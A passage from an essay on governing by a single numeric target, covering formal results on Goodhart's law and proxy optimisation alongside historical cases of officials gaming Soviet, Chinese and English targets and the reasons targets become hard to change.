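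The losses also come late. Moving from 50 units of *x* to 80 lowers the value by only 5 per cent in the sum and 20 per cent in the product. A society that started with 20 units of *x* and 80 of *y* would gain until it had 50 of each. Its officials could then truthfully say that raising *x* had always made things better, even though the next 50 units would make them worse.

### When the measure leaves something out

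Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about objectives that omit something people value. They had in mind an AI system with an incomplete objective, but the proof works equally well for a government. They assumed that:

- people value several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better;
- each attribute uses up limited resources and has a floor below which it cannot fall;
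- the objective counts only some of the attributes, and more of any of those raises it;
- whoever pursues the objective continues until it is as high as resources allow.

If this process settles down, every attribute the measure omits ends up at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, someone could take a little from it and use the resources to raise one that the measure includes. That would raise the objective, so it could not have been at its maximum.

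That might be harmless if the floors are high enough. A second theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives the condition under which the harm can be unlimited. Roughly, a government that keeps changing the world in any one direction must eventually either run out of resources or push value below some chosen level. If this holds for every level, pursuing an incomplete objective eventually pushes value below any given level, as long as the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Otherwise, there is no such guarantee.

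They also found that changing the objective along the way helps under some conditions. The objective should count the attributes that currently add most to value for the resources they use. In the table's second row, for example, another unit of *y* adds twice as much as another unit of *x* if value is the sum, and four times as much if it depends on the product, so the society should switch to measuring *y*. Each change increases value as long as the changes come often enough and the government wastes nothing it takes from the omitted goods. The process stops working when the most valuable omitted attribute matters as much as the ones the objective counts. To guarantee the best possible outcome, the government must also hold every omitted attribute constant between revisions and build each new objective from the most and least valuable attributes.

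This is an argument for reviewing a target often, especially when policy is changing a country quickly. Frequent review is in tension with Hanson's advice to change futarchy's welfare formula slowly so that old bets don't pile up. It also requires whoever pursues the target to let others revise it.

### Rare errors and hard selection

Even a measure that leaves nothing out contains errors, and the size of the rare errors can matter more than the size of the typical ones. Suppose a ministry scores 10,000 proposals whose true benefits are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Most scores are within 1 point of the truth, but misplaced decimal points have added 50 to the scores of ten proposals, good and bad alike. If the ministry funds the top 1,000, it gets those ten mis-scored proposals and 990 very good ones, for an average benefit above 9. If it funds only the top ten, all of them are mis-scored,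 and their average benefit is about 5, no better than a random draw. Without the misplaced decimal points, the top ten would have averaged nearly 10.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved both halves of this for errors that are unrelated to true value. The result depends on whether the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors, though rare, are far more common than under a bell curve. If errors are heavy-tailed and true values much less so, choosing only options with higher and higher scores eventually does no better than choosing at random. If very large errors are rare enough, and there is no limit to how good an option can be, the expected value of the chosen options rises without limit. The results differ because a very high score comes from whichever of the two, error or true value, more often produces extreme numbers.

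A high correlation between a measure and its goal does not always make it safe to choose only the options that score highest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, suggest a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top half of options can be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent, and safely selecting the top 1 per cent takes a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors instead follow a bell curve, their rough formula implies that a correlation of 0.99 would be enough to select about one option in 50 billion.

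The correlation can also weaken without causing harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, describe cases where value and error both follow bell curves. Among the very highest scores, the measure barely predicts which option is better, yet the options as a group keep improving as the required score rises. They call this "benign". *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful as the errors become heavier-tailed relative to the goal.

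Pursuing a measure does more harm when its errors are largest where true value is lowest. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which harder selection drives true value to its minimum. Surprisingly, value falls faster in this example when the errors have a lighter tail, so the size of rare errors does not fully predict the harm once errors and value are linked. Gaming could easily create such a link, because the worst-performing offices have the most reason to distort their figures.

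Researchers don't yet know how often governments face heavy-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that researchers have found heavy-tailed distributions in much of economics, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of which real tasks have them. Until someone does that work, the cautious policy is to use a measure to rule out bad options and choose among the rest on other grounds. Futarchy would do almost the opposite, since anyone could propose a bill and traders would approve whatever they expect to raise the formula's value.

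### Knowing when to stop

Infant mortality is probably among the better targets where registration is reliable, because deaths are hard to hide and the obvious ways to lower the rate, such as clean water and trained midwives, help nearly everyone. A proxy is more likely to stay useful if the goods it omits improve along with it or can't fall far, if the people judged by it have little control over the reported figure, if its errors stay small at the extremes, and if the government doesn't push very hard to meet the target.

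In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Neth accepts the usual distinction between a true value and a simplified proxy for it, but questions the standard account of when pursuing the proxy does harm. He thinks Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for such harm is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

The condition is too weak because meeting it doesn't mean that anybody ends up worse off than they started. In Neth's example, a society values the sum of happiness and beauty, and each extra unit of either takes twice as much to produce as the one before. If the society pursues only happiness, it ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This is a loss if it began with 3 units of each and a small gain if it began with 2, but the condition holds in both cases. The condition is also too strong because it excludes any view on which there is a limit to how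 bad things can get, even though pursuing a proxy can do harm on such views too.

Neth proposes two conditions to replace it. Under Minimal Balance, the best achievable state always includes more than the minimum of at least one good that the proxy omits, so maximising the proxy never produces the best state. Under Actual Balance, some omitted good is above its minimum today, and any state that reduced it to the minimum would be worse than today's. Maximising the proxy therefore eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

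Actual Balance can fail in a poor society. Suppose the society in the table uses its resources so badly that it has only 16 units of *x* and 9 of *y*. If value is the sum of the square roots, it now has 7 and would rise to 10 by switching to 100 units of *x* and no *y*. If value is the square root of the product, it now has 12 and would fall to zero with the same switch. This may be part of why pursuing output alone looks more defensible in a poor country than in a rich one, though only if output can substitute for what it displaces.

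Neth is sceptical of the proposal to keep updating the proxy because it requires a government to know how much each attribute matters at every moment, including the ones it can't measure. A government that knew this would have little need for a proxy. Using several proxies helps, but they may all omit the same thing. He prefers what he calls "chill optimization", in which a government pursues the best available proxy, stops if things start getting worse, and tries to construct a better one. He finds this plausible for public policy and thinks the whole argument counts against policies that focus exclusively on GDP.

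A government can follow Neth's advice without measuring what it values, but it has to notice when life is getting worse. The target's effects may be delayed, and a drought or a hostile neighbour may be to blame for the decline instead. The advice doesn't help a society that has defined "better" as a higher number. Neth also sets aside the legal or institutional reasons a government may have to keep pursuing the target after everyone has noticed the damage.

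## What happened when officials were judged by numbers

A Soviet factory manager who could see that a target was doing harm usually had to pursue it anyway, because his income depended on it. Planners gave each factory an annual output target, often in tonnes, metres or roubles. A manager earned a large bonus for meeting the target but generally got none for reaching 99 per cent of it. In the early 1950s the economist Joseph Berliner interviewed émigrés who had worked in Soviet industry. They said managers hoarded materials, understated what their factories could produce, and favoured whichever products counted most towards the plan. The émigrés may have remembered the system at its worst, and interviews can't show how much these habits reduced output. But Soviet newspapers complained about the same things, so Berliner's informants probably didn't invent them.

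### Why managers held back

Managers had reason to understate their factory's capacity because planners raised next year's target if the factory met or beat this year's. Bhaskar explains in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that this gave managers less reason to work hard in the current year. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, described raising targets this way as "an almost universal feature of economic planning" and worked out how a manager should respond.

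A simple example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a manager gains 1 rouble for each tonne above target and loses 1 rouble for each tonne below. Planners then move next year's target halfway towards this year's output. The manager normally hits his target exactly, but this year he produces one extra tonne before returning to his usual output.

A manager who produces an extra tonne earns 1 rouble this year. Next year his target is half a tonne higher, so he loses 50 kopecks. Planners see the shortfall and reverse half of the increase, so the year after he is a quarter of a tonne short and loses another 25 kopecks. The loss keeps halving each year, to 12.5 kopecks, then 6.25. All the losses add up to 1 rouble, so a manager who cares equally about every year gains nothing from the extra tonne.

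If he cares somewhat less about later years, he keeps part of the bonus:

effective bonus = b × r / (r + λ)

Here b is the official bonus per tonne, r is the rate at which he discounts the future, and λ is the share of any excess that planners add to the next target. If r is 10 per cent and λ is one half, the effective bonus is about 17 kopecks. Planners could restore most of the incentive by lowering λ, but their targets would then take longer to catch up with what factories could do.

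The formula holds only if the manager expects to stay in his job. A manager who expects to move to another factory in January can count on keeping the whole rouble, because his successor will inherit the higher target. The formula also doesn't measure how much output the Soviet Union lost to the ratchet, since nobody observed the effort that managers held back.

There is experimental evidence that people respond in this way. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory when there was no competition in the labour market, but competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. Soviet managers had few rival employers to turn to, so the result without competition is probably the more relevant one, though a laboratory game is very different from running a steel mill.

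The ratchet effect complicates the case for reviewing targets often. A government can change which goods a target includes without discouraging anyone, but if it raises an office's target whenever that office does well, the best offices learn to hide how much they can do.

### Grain targets in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise farm and industrial output very quickly. While Soviet managers tended to understate what they could produce, Chinese officials competed to announce record harvests, which the *People's Daily* celebrated in hundreds of articles. According to figures compiled in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025), reported national grain output was 88 per cent too high in 1958 and 59 per cent too high in 1959. Between 1957 and 1959 actual output fell by 13 per cent, while the state took 40 per cent more grain.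 About 30 million people died in the famine that followed.

The false reports helped cause the famine as well as hide it, because the state based its grain demands on them. Officials had to collect 80 to 90 per cent of each area's surplus. Suppose a county harvests 100 tonnes and needs 70 for food, seed and animals. If its officials report the harvest accurately and the state takes 85 per cent of the surplus, the county gives up about 26 tonnes. If they overstate the harvest by 88 per cent, the reported surplus is 118 tonnes, and 85 per cent of that is 100 tonnes, the entire crop. The figures in this example are invented, apart from the two percentages. Officials who couldn't find the grain they had reported accused farmers of hiding it, ransacked homes and denied people their rations.

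Some provinces took far more grain than others. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) proposed that ambition explained much of the difference. They compared provinces led by full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members. Alternates had more to gain from impressing Mao, because promotion to full membership brought much greater privileges and power. Full members had little chance of rising further. Kung and Chen reported that excess procurement was about 3 per cent higher under alternates, which corresponded to roughly 1.1 more deaths per thousand people. They also reported that political rank alone explained about 17 per cent of the excess death rate.

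These figures are no longer safe to use. In a 2023 expression of concern, the editors of the American Political Science Review warned that *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. The possible errors include wrongly calculated indicators and inaccurate descriptions of some of the statistical models. They are hard to confirm or rule out because the authors say the original data are unavailable.

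*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) compared only leaders who ranked just above and just below the line separating full members from alternates. These leaders should be alike in most other ways, so this is a better test in principle. The gap in procurement near the line was three times the average gap between the two groups. But the result is fragile, because China had fewer than 30 provinces and only a handful of leaders can have been close to the line.

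He and Wu, who have much more data, argue instead that officials were afraid. In 1957 and 1958, just before the Leap, the party branded nearly half a million people as "rightists" and sent many of them to labour camps. Criticising the grain policy was one of the main reasons for the label. He and Wu collected the number of victims from the official histories of 1,389 counties, which had an average of 180 each. They tested whether grain collection and deaths rose more after 1958 in counties that had purged more people.

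Officials in heavily purged counties were more likely to exaggerate the harvest, and exaggerated it by more. A county with 226 purge victims was also 11 percentage points more likely than one with 55 to have less than 165 kilograms of grain left per person for the year, about the official minimum for a city dweller who did little physical work. Its expected death rate in a famine year was about 28 per thousand, compared with 26 in the county with 55 victims.

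About a third of counties have no figure for victims, and the published figures may be too low. He and Wu calculate that their result on deaths would no longer hold if famine counties had overstated their victims by more than 18 per cent. That seems unlikely, since local histories had more reason to understate them. A harder problem is that counties with zealous politics may have both purged more people and taken more grain. He and Wu try to address this by comparing counties that the Communist army occupied at slightly different times during the civil war. The counties it occupied later had more victims and more famine deaths. This makes fear a plausible cause, but the timing of the occupation could have affected a county's politics in other ways.

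### Whether growth earned promotion

After Mao's death the party put economic growth at the centre of its programme. Many economists came to believe that it also ran a kind of tournament in which local leaders competed for promotion by raising GDP. The best-known evidence comes from Li and Zhou's *Political turnover and economic performance* (2005). They followed China's top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and found that those with faster-growing economies were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts.

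Later work has been much less favourable to Li and Zhou's result. In 2010 a team that included the political economist Ran Tao tried to reproduce it and reported that it disappeared once they corrected errors in the data. In *Meritocracy or Patronage* (2024), Su and Tao studied provincial leaders from 1978 to 2020 and found that economic performance did not raise a leader's chances of promotion, but having worked with one of the central leaders did.

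Results for leaders of prefectures, the level below provinces, have had similar problems. The economist Michael Wiebe repeated the main studies and found that their positive results depended on data errors or on particular choices of statistical model. In a summary reproduced in *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), he concludes that "the literature is wrong". He did find some evidence that growth helped the leaders of counties, the level below prefectures.

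None of these studies has direct evidence of how party leaders choose whom to promote. Researchers infer it from who was promoted, and a talented official may both achieve growth and gain powerful friends. Finding that growth had no effect on promotion also doesn't prove that officials ignored growth, because they may have wrongly believed it would help them.

The party's written procedures suggest that officials were never judged on growth alone. Under guidelines from 2009, colleagues and subordinates grade an official on virtue, ability, diligence, achievement and integrity. Some local governments also score officials on a points table. In 2017 Laiwu, a district in Shandong province, scored the leaders of its townships out of 1,000 points across 38 items. Construction projects and attracting investment were worth 100 points each, but party-building items made up 23 per cent of the total.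 A leader who failed on certain items, including pollution, food safety and deaths from fire, was disqualified however well the economy had done.

Even leaders who want to promote people for results need to know what the results were. *The Limits of Meritocracy* shows that when China enforced its limits on births, mayors who reported better enforcement were more likely to be promoted, but a measure that mayors couldn't manipulate did not predict promotion. The government apparently meant to reward ability but ended up rewarding favourable reports.

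### Deaths below a ceiling, dust above the reported level

In 2004 China's government began giving each province an annual ceiling for several kinds of accidental death, such as deaths in traffic or at work. Exceeding a ceiling could block officials' promotions. Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied the programme in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017) by comparing provinces' reported deaths with their ceilings.

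If a province has a ceiling of 1,000 deaths, its officials can make roads and mines safer, but they can't control the total precisely enough to ensure 995 deaths. Accurate figures should fall just above the ceiling almost as often as just below it. But Fisman and Wang found that, for each category of death, many reports fell just below the ceiling and few fell just above it, which suggests that officials adjusted the numbers.

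Some of the improvement may still have been real. Reported deaths fell further in provinces that extended the incentives to city officials. That could be because city officials enforced safety rules or because more people now had a reason to hide deaths, and the study can't fully separate the two. A province with fewer deaths got a lower ceiling the next year, but Fisman and Wang found no sign that provinces reported extra deaths to keep their ceilings high, perhaps because officials didn't want to explain a rise in deaths to Beijing.

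Fisman told the American Economic Association that people should imagine being the safety inspector, and expect the inspector to respond to strong incentives both by making things safer and by manipulating the figures. He said he was not arguing for or against such incentives.

Air pollution data allow a clearer test of manipulation, because China changed how the readings were collected. Local officials had air quality targets, and for years local agencies collected and reported the data. From about 2012 the central government introduced monitors that sent their readings automatically. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), by Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu, makes 654 separate comparisons of readings just before and just after the switch.

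Reported concentrations of PM10, small particles in the air, rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. Actual pollution can't have risen by a third on the day each city switched. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that people had been buying too little protection because they trusted the old figures. Old equipment or careless sampling might explain part of the gap, and the comparison can't show who altered a reading or whether anyone did so deliberately. But carelessness alone seems unlikely to have made the air look so much cleaner.

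### Growth seen from space

National governments can also gain, at home and abroad, from reporting high economic growth, because it makes them look successful. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared the reported GDP of 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 with the brightness of their lights at night, which satellites record and governments can't easily fake.

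Night-time light is a crude measure of output, since growth from paving roads usually produces more light than growth from selling software. Martínez therefore used it to compare countries rather than to estimate any one country's true GDP. He found that the same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in less free countries. His estimates imply that autocracies overstate annual growth by as much as 35 per cent, so an economy that really grew by 4 per cent might report 5.4 per cent.

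Martínez tested many differences between autocracies and democracies that might make growth in autocracies produce less light, including the mix of industries, the spread of electricity and the quality of statistical offices, and none explained the gap. The pattern also looks like exaggeration, because the gap was larger where governments had more to gain from a high figure and in the parts of GDP that outsiders find hardest to check. It was absent in countries poor enough to qualify for the World Bank's cheapest aid, which a government might lose by appearing richer. These results don't show which autocracies exaggerate, and the average gap is no basis for correcting a particular country's figures.

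### Growth targets in 2026

China and Vietnam still set growth targets, but China has lowered its target while Vietnam has raised its own. China's government set a target of 4.5 to 5 per cent for 2026, after aiming for about 5 per cent in each of the three previous years. Vietnam's National Assembly set one of at least 10 per cent, although the economy had grown by about 8 per cent in 2025. Vietnam's government also assigns growth targets to individual provinces, so local leaders know how much they have to contribute to the national figure.

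China has become more cautious about judging officials by numbers. Under the party's 2019 regulations, assessors must not judge anyone solely by regional GDP, growth rankings or opinion polls, and must consider the costs and quality of development. By contrast, Vietnam's revised law on civil servants, in force since July 2025, ties their ratings more closely to the measurable results of their work.

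A lower target with a range gives Chinese officials more room to report a disappointing year honestly. Vietnam's leaders have chosen a target that the country has rarely if ever reached, which puts more pressure on the people who must meet it. That pressure could speed up construction and permits, as the target's supporters hope. The Chinese evidence suggests that it could also lead officials to inflate economic statistics.

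### Hospital waiting times in England

In 2000 many patients in England's National Health Service waited over a year for planned operations. The government set a maximum wait and kept lowering it, from 18 months in 2001 to 6 months by the end of 2005. Under this regime, which people called "targets and terror", the government published each hospital's results, gave successful hospitals more freedom, and threatened to dismiss the managers of those that failed.

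Scotland had a very similar health service but did not adopt the regime. In *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), Carol Propper and colleagues measured how far the share of people with long waits fell in England and subtracted the change in Scotland. In a hypothetical example, if the share fell from 25 to 10 per cent in England and from 22 to 20 per cent in Scotland, they would credit the targets with a reduction of 13 percentage points.

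Propper and colleagues found that long waits fell in England relative to Scotland in both published and unpublished data, though the size of the fall differed. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), they then looked for the damage that the theory of neglected tasks would predict, but found no evidence that hospitals had taken effort away from less closely watched work or that patients were in worse health when they left.

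The comparison covers only two countries, and it assumes that waits would have moved in parallel without the targets, though English health spending was rising fast at the time. Hospitals also reported their own waiting figures. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament, found that nine hospital trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients. So England's managers cheated too, at least occasionally, but an outside body with access to the records caught some of them and published the details.

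The emergency departments' target was to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all patients within four hours of arrival. Hospitals that missed it faced financial penalties and unwelcome attention. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye studied the effects in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018).

A graph of waiting times has a tall spike just before the four-hour limit, like the cluster of Chinese provinces just below their death ceilings. This spike is easier to explain innocently, because a doctor can choose to see a patient at three hours and fifty minutes. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye estimated what the graph would have looked like without the target by fitting a smooth curve to the waiting times far from the limit. They compared the outcomes of patients near the limit with what the curve implied.

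They estimated that the target cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. It also led doctors to order more tests and treatment in the emergency department and to admit more patients to hospital wards. The extra admissions cost money and can look like gaming, because admitting patients ends their measured wait. But deaths among affected patients fell by 14 per cent. To find out whether the admissions or the shorter waits were responsible, the economists compared patients with different conditions and hospitals with different levels of crowding. They concluded that the shorter waits probably saved the lives.

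The result depends on the smooth curve being right, since nobody can observe the same patients without the target. It also applies only to people whose waits the target changed, so it doesn't mean deaths in English emergency departments fell by 14 per cent. But hospitals could not have produced the result by altering their own waiting figures, because the deaths come from separate official records.

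### Who measures, and what else is protected

The cases differ in who produced the figure and in what stopped officials from sacrificing everything else to it.

| Case | Who produced the figure | What protected other goals |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet output | The factory, with some state checks | Little, since the bonus depended on the plan |
| Great Leap grain | Local officials | Almost nothing, since objecting was dangerous |
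| Chinese accident ceilings | The authorities under the ceiling | Other items in officials' assessments |
| Chinese air quality | Local agencies, then automatic monitors | Other items in officials' assessments |
| English planned operations | Hospitals, with outside audit | Doctors' duties to patients, and public scrutiny |
| English emergency care | Hospitals for waits, official records for deaths | Doctors' judgement, and an allowance for exceptions |

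The evidence for independent measurement is fairly strong. When China automated its monitors, the readings jumped even though the cities, officials and targets were the same as the day before. Martínez found more apparent exaggeration where outsiders had less chance to check. Independent measurement would probably have saved many lives during the Great Leap, because an honest count of the harvest would have lowered the amount of grain the state demanded. It would have helped Soviet industry less, because even an accurate count of a factory's output wouldn't have given its manager a reason to make what customers needed.

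It is harder to test whether protecting other goals helps. None of these studies compares two otherwise similar places where only one protected them. England also had elections, a free press, a growing health budget and a target that most patients would have chosen, and any of these could explain why its targets did more good than harm. He and Wu's comparison of Chinese counties comes closest to a test. The purge taught officials that questioning grain policy could ruin them. Officials left people less to eat in counties where it had claimed more victims.

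A government can also protect other goals by allowing exceptions to the target. England's four-hour emergency standard originally covered 98 per cent of patients. The government lowered this to 95 per cent in 2010, so a hospital could keep one patient in twenty for longer than four hours and still meet the standard. Doctors could use that allowance for patients who needed more time. Officials collecting grain in 1959 had no such allowance for villages with no grain left.

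## How a target becomes hard to change

A target is usually easier to drop in its first year than in its thirtieth, even if support for it has not grown. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, attributes this kind of rigidity to increasing returns, where each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more attractive compared with the alternatives.

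He illustrates the idea with an urn that contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the second rises from a half to two thirds. Nobody can predict the final mix, but the proportions settle, and by the thousandth draw one more ball changes them by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Luck in the first few draws therefore affects the final mix far more than later draws do.

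The economist Brian Arthur identified four conditions that produce increasing returns in technology, and Pierson argues that they are common in politics too. A target can easily meet all four. Suppose a country adopts average life satisfaction. It pays a large sum to set up a survey, which it can then repeat cheaply. Its analysts get better at estimating how a clinic or a bus route affects the scores. Councils and foreign governments adopt the same scale so that they can compare results, which makes it more useful to existing users. Students train in it because they expect it to last, which makes it more likely to last. A better measure could fail to replace it, because it would start with none of these advantages.

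The economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected in 1995 that markets usually prevent such mistakes, since an investor can profit by backing a technology with better long-run prospects. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better political institution or raise venture capital for one. When politicians change course, the drawbacks appear before the next election, but most of the benefits come after their successors take office. He adds that people correct political mistakes slowly because they have nothing like prices to help them judge what is working in politics. A single target would partly solve this problem, because officials could see which policies raised the number, but they would have no similar way to measure whether the target itself was a good one.

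### Laws that outlast their supporters

Suppose a constitution makes growth in national income the purpose of policy, and amending it takes two thirds of a 300-member parliament. If 190 members come to prefer another target, they outnumber the rest by 80 but fall 10 votes short of the 200 they need. Pierson's real examples of such barriers are the European Union's unanimity rules and the several supermajorities needed to amend the United States constitution.

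People who make a target hard to change often have good reasons. They may expect their rivals to win the next election, and give up their own control of a policy so that those rivals can't control it either. They may also gain from making a promise they can't break. A king who gives parliament control of taxation makes it safer for merchants to invest, and firms may set their prices in line with an inflation target if the government can't easily abandon it. Being hard to change can therefore be much of the reason a good target works, even though it also keeps bad targets in place.

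Ordinary laws also last surprisingly long. *How long do policy changes matter* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) tracked more than 800 policies that American states put to close referendums after 1900. A hundred years later, just under 80 per cent of those that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that had barely failed. Because only a small share of the vote separated the two groups, they should have been much alike beforehand, so the referendum result itself probably explains most of the gap.

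Freitas-Groff thinks the best explanation is that people stop paying attention once the vote is over. Policies that affected more people directly, or got more news coverage before the election, were less likely to last. This suggests that inattention protects the details of a measure better than it protects a headline target. Newspapers report growth every quarter, but few voters will ask why Bhutan's happiness index requires eight hours of sleep. He also found hints that policies people can adjust by degrees, such as taxes, are less likely to last. A government may find it easier to lower its growth target by half a point than to stop targeting growth.

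### People who have adapted to the target

Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, suggest that bad policies survive because, once a policy begins, people make investments that pay off only if it continues. The usual explanation is that the people who benefit from a policy organise to defend it. But farmers strong enough to keep a subsidy were presumably strong enough to obtain it in the first place, so this explanation doesn't show why introducing the subsidy would make it harder to remove.

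Suppose a government with an output target subsidises steel, because steelworks raise output quickly. A firm can earn 10 million a year making furniture, 13 million making steel with the subsidy, or 7 million making steel without it. Changing industry costs 2 million each time. While the firm still makes furniture, the subsidy is worth 1 million to it:

13 − 2 − 10 = 1

Once it has moved into steel, losing the subsidy would send it back to furniture, where it would have 10 − 2 = 8 million left after the move. The subsidy is now worth 5 million:

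13 − (10 − 2) = 5

The firm will therefore spend up to five times as much on lobbying to keep the subsidy as it would have spent to get it. The difference is always twice the cost of moving. Ending the subsidy also helps the country less than never starting it would have, because the firm has already paid for one move and would have to pay for another. For both reasons, a politician who would have refused to introduce the subsidy may agree to keep it.

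The model allows only the firm to lobby. If the citizens who pay for the subsidy were equally well organised, they could outbid the firm and the subsidy would end. Freitas-Groff found no sign that policies create their own support over time, which counts against this mechanism as a general explanation. But he studied many kinds of state laws, and probably few of them led people to rebuild a business. An output target that directs investment for decades gives many more people a reason to adapt.

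Pensioners are somewhat like the steel firm, because they plan their retirement around a formula and often can't go back to work if it changes. Under Britain's "triple lock", the state pension rises each year by the highest of price inflation, earnings growth and 2.5 per cent. Professional Pensions' *Prime minister Andy Burnham confirms he will adjust triple lock* (2026) reports that the government will change the formula, but only from 2030. So a government can decide to change a formula even when a large group depends on it, though in this case it gave more than three years' notice.

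Changing the target can also lower people's rank. A province with the country's highest income might rank tenth in life satisfaction, which would give its governor a reason to oppose the new measure even if the national budget stayed the same.

### Contracts written on a number

Britain's Retail Prices Index (RPI) shows how hard it can be to correct a measure after people have written it into contracts. Professional Pensions' *ONS downgrade increases pressure on trustees to drop RPI* reports that statisticians stripped the index of its status as a "national statistic" after respondents to a consultation overwhelmingly rejected a change in how to calculate it. The statisticians continued to publish the index. The RPI measures inflation rather than how good a society is, but a society's official goal could easily be written into the same kinds of contract.

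In 2019 the UK Statistics Authority proposed to calculate the Retail Prices Index (RPI) with the methods of a newer index. The law required it to consult the Bank of England, because some government bonds pay their holders according to the RPI. Broadbent (2019), a deputy governor of the Bank, replied that the change would probably lower RPI inflation by about one percentage point a year. He put the index-linked debt at around £440 billion, and cited a 2011 estimate that pension schemes owed another £650 billion to £800 billion in payments linked to the index. Over 20 years, a £10,000 pension grows to about £21,900 if it rises by 4 per cent a year, but to about £18,100 if it rises by 3 per cent.

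The Bank's finding gave the Chancellor of the Exchequer a veto until the last of certain bonds matures in 2030, and he used it. In its *Response to the joint consultation on reforming the methodology*, the UK Statistics Authority called the Retail Prices Index (RPI) "not fit for purpose" and said that it would correct it in February 2030. Until then, the law requires the Authority to keep publishing the index every month. According to Crossland Solicitors' *March 2026 inflation data* (2026), inflation that month was 4.1 per cent by the RPI and 3.3 per cent by the main consumer price index.

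The public consultation drew 831 written responses, of which 257 came from members of the British Airways pension scheme. HM Treasury and UK Statistics Authority's *A Response to the Consultation on the Reform to Retail Prices Index* (2020) records that 106 respondents accepted the proposed method as statistically rigorous, but 47 of these added that its rigour was beside the point. For them it largely was, because they cared about their index-linked payments, which a more accurate figure would reduce.

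But contracts entrench a measure only while they last. Broadbent noted that the Bank might reach a different view if the Authority announced the change long before making it, and no further consent is needed once the last of the relevant bonds matures. A government that wants to be able to change the measure could therefore write shorter-term contracts or include a clause specifying what happens if it changes. Bets already placed on a welfare formula under futarchy would raise a milder version of the same problem.

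### Who reaches the top

A target can also change who holds power, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose an administration starts with equal numbers of officials who are good at raising output and officials who are good at something else, such as settling disputes. At each promotion, those good at raising output are three times as likely to advance. They outnumber the others by 3 to 1 after one promotion, 9 to 1 after two, and 27 to 1 after three, so they make up 96 per cent of the top rank.

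The people at the top then decide whether to keep the target. They may keep it out of self-interest, because a new one would make their main skill less valuable, or because they sincerely believe that nothing matters more than output, having spent their careers watching it pay for roads and hospitals. They can also write the next set of promotion rules. Pierson regards this power as a separate source of increasing returns in politics, since people with authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour, which may turn a small initial advantage into a large one.

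The evidence for this mechanism is thin. The studies of promotion in China are too disputed to settle it, and a system that promotes friends of the leadership selects for connections rather than skill at meeting the target. The example also assumes that different targets require different talents. An official who is good at raising output may be a good administrator in general, who would do equally well under a new target and have little reason to resist it.

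### When the measure becomes a value

To govern by one measure, officials have to express very different things in a common unit, which sociologists call commensuration. A ministry planning a reservoir might once have argued about whether a town's water was worth the loss of a village, but after commensuration it compares two sums of money. Officials learn to argue in that unit, and a loss that nobody has converted into it becomes awkward to mention.

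The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials rely on quantitative methods most when outsiders distrust their judgement. American army engineers developed strict rules for weighing costs and benefits while rival agencies and private interests were attacking their projects. French state engineers, whose standing was more secure, could rely more on their own discretion. If Porter is right, a distrusted official has a particular reason to keep a bad measure, because it protects her against the charge of favouritism. To argue for a better one, she would have to appeal to the very judgement that outsiders distrust.

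Some people go further and adopt the measure as their own value. Nguyen (2024) names this process in *Value Capture*. In Nguyen's account, a person or group starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. An institution offers a simplified version of those values, often a number, which comes to dominate their reasoning even though they haven't adapted it to their own circumstances.

His main example comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants often chose between them by reading about their missions, visiting and talking to people. Some schools specialised in research, others in corporate law or in serving local minorities. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants tried to get into the "best" school, which they took to be the one ranked highest.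 Schools that kept to an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, and most eventually gave up that mission.

Nguyen notes that a dean may pursue a higher rank only because the school needs the money. If the magazine stopped publishing its list, that dean could return to the old mission with relief. A student who has come to care about rank for its own sake would look for another list. Governments can remove an incentive by repealing the rule behind it, but repeal has much less effect on people who have come to value the measure itself.

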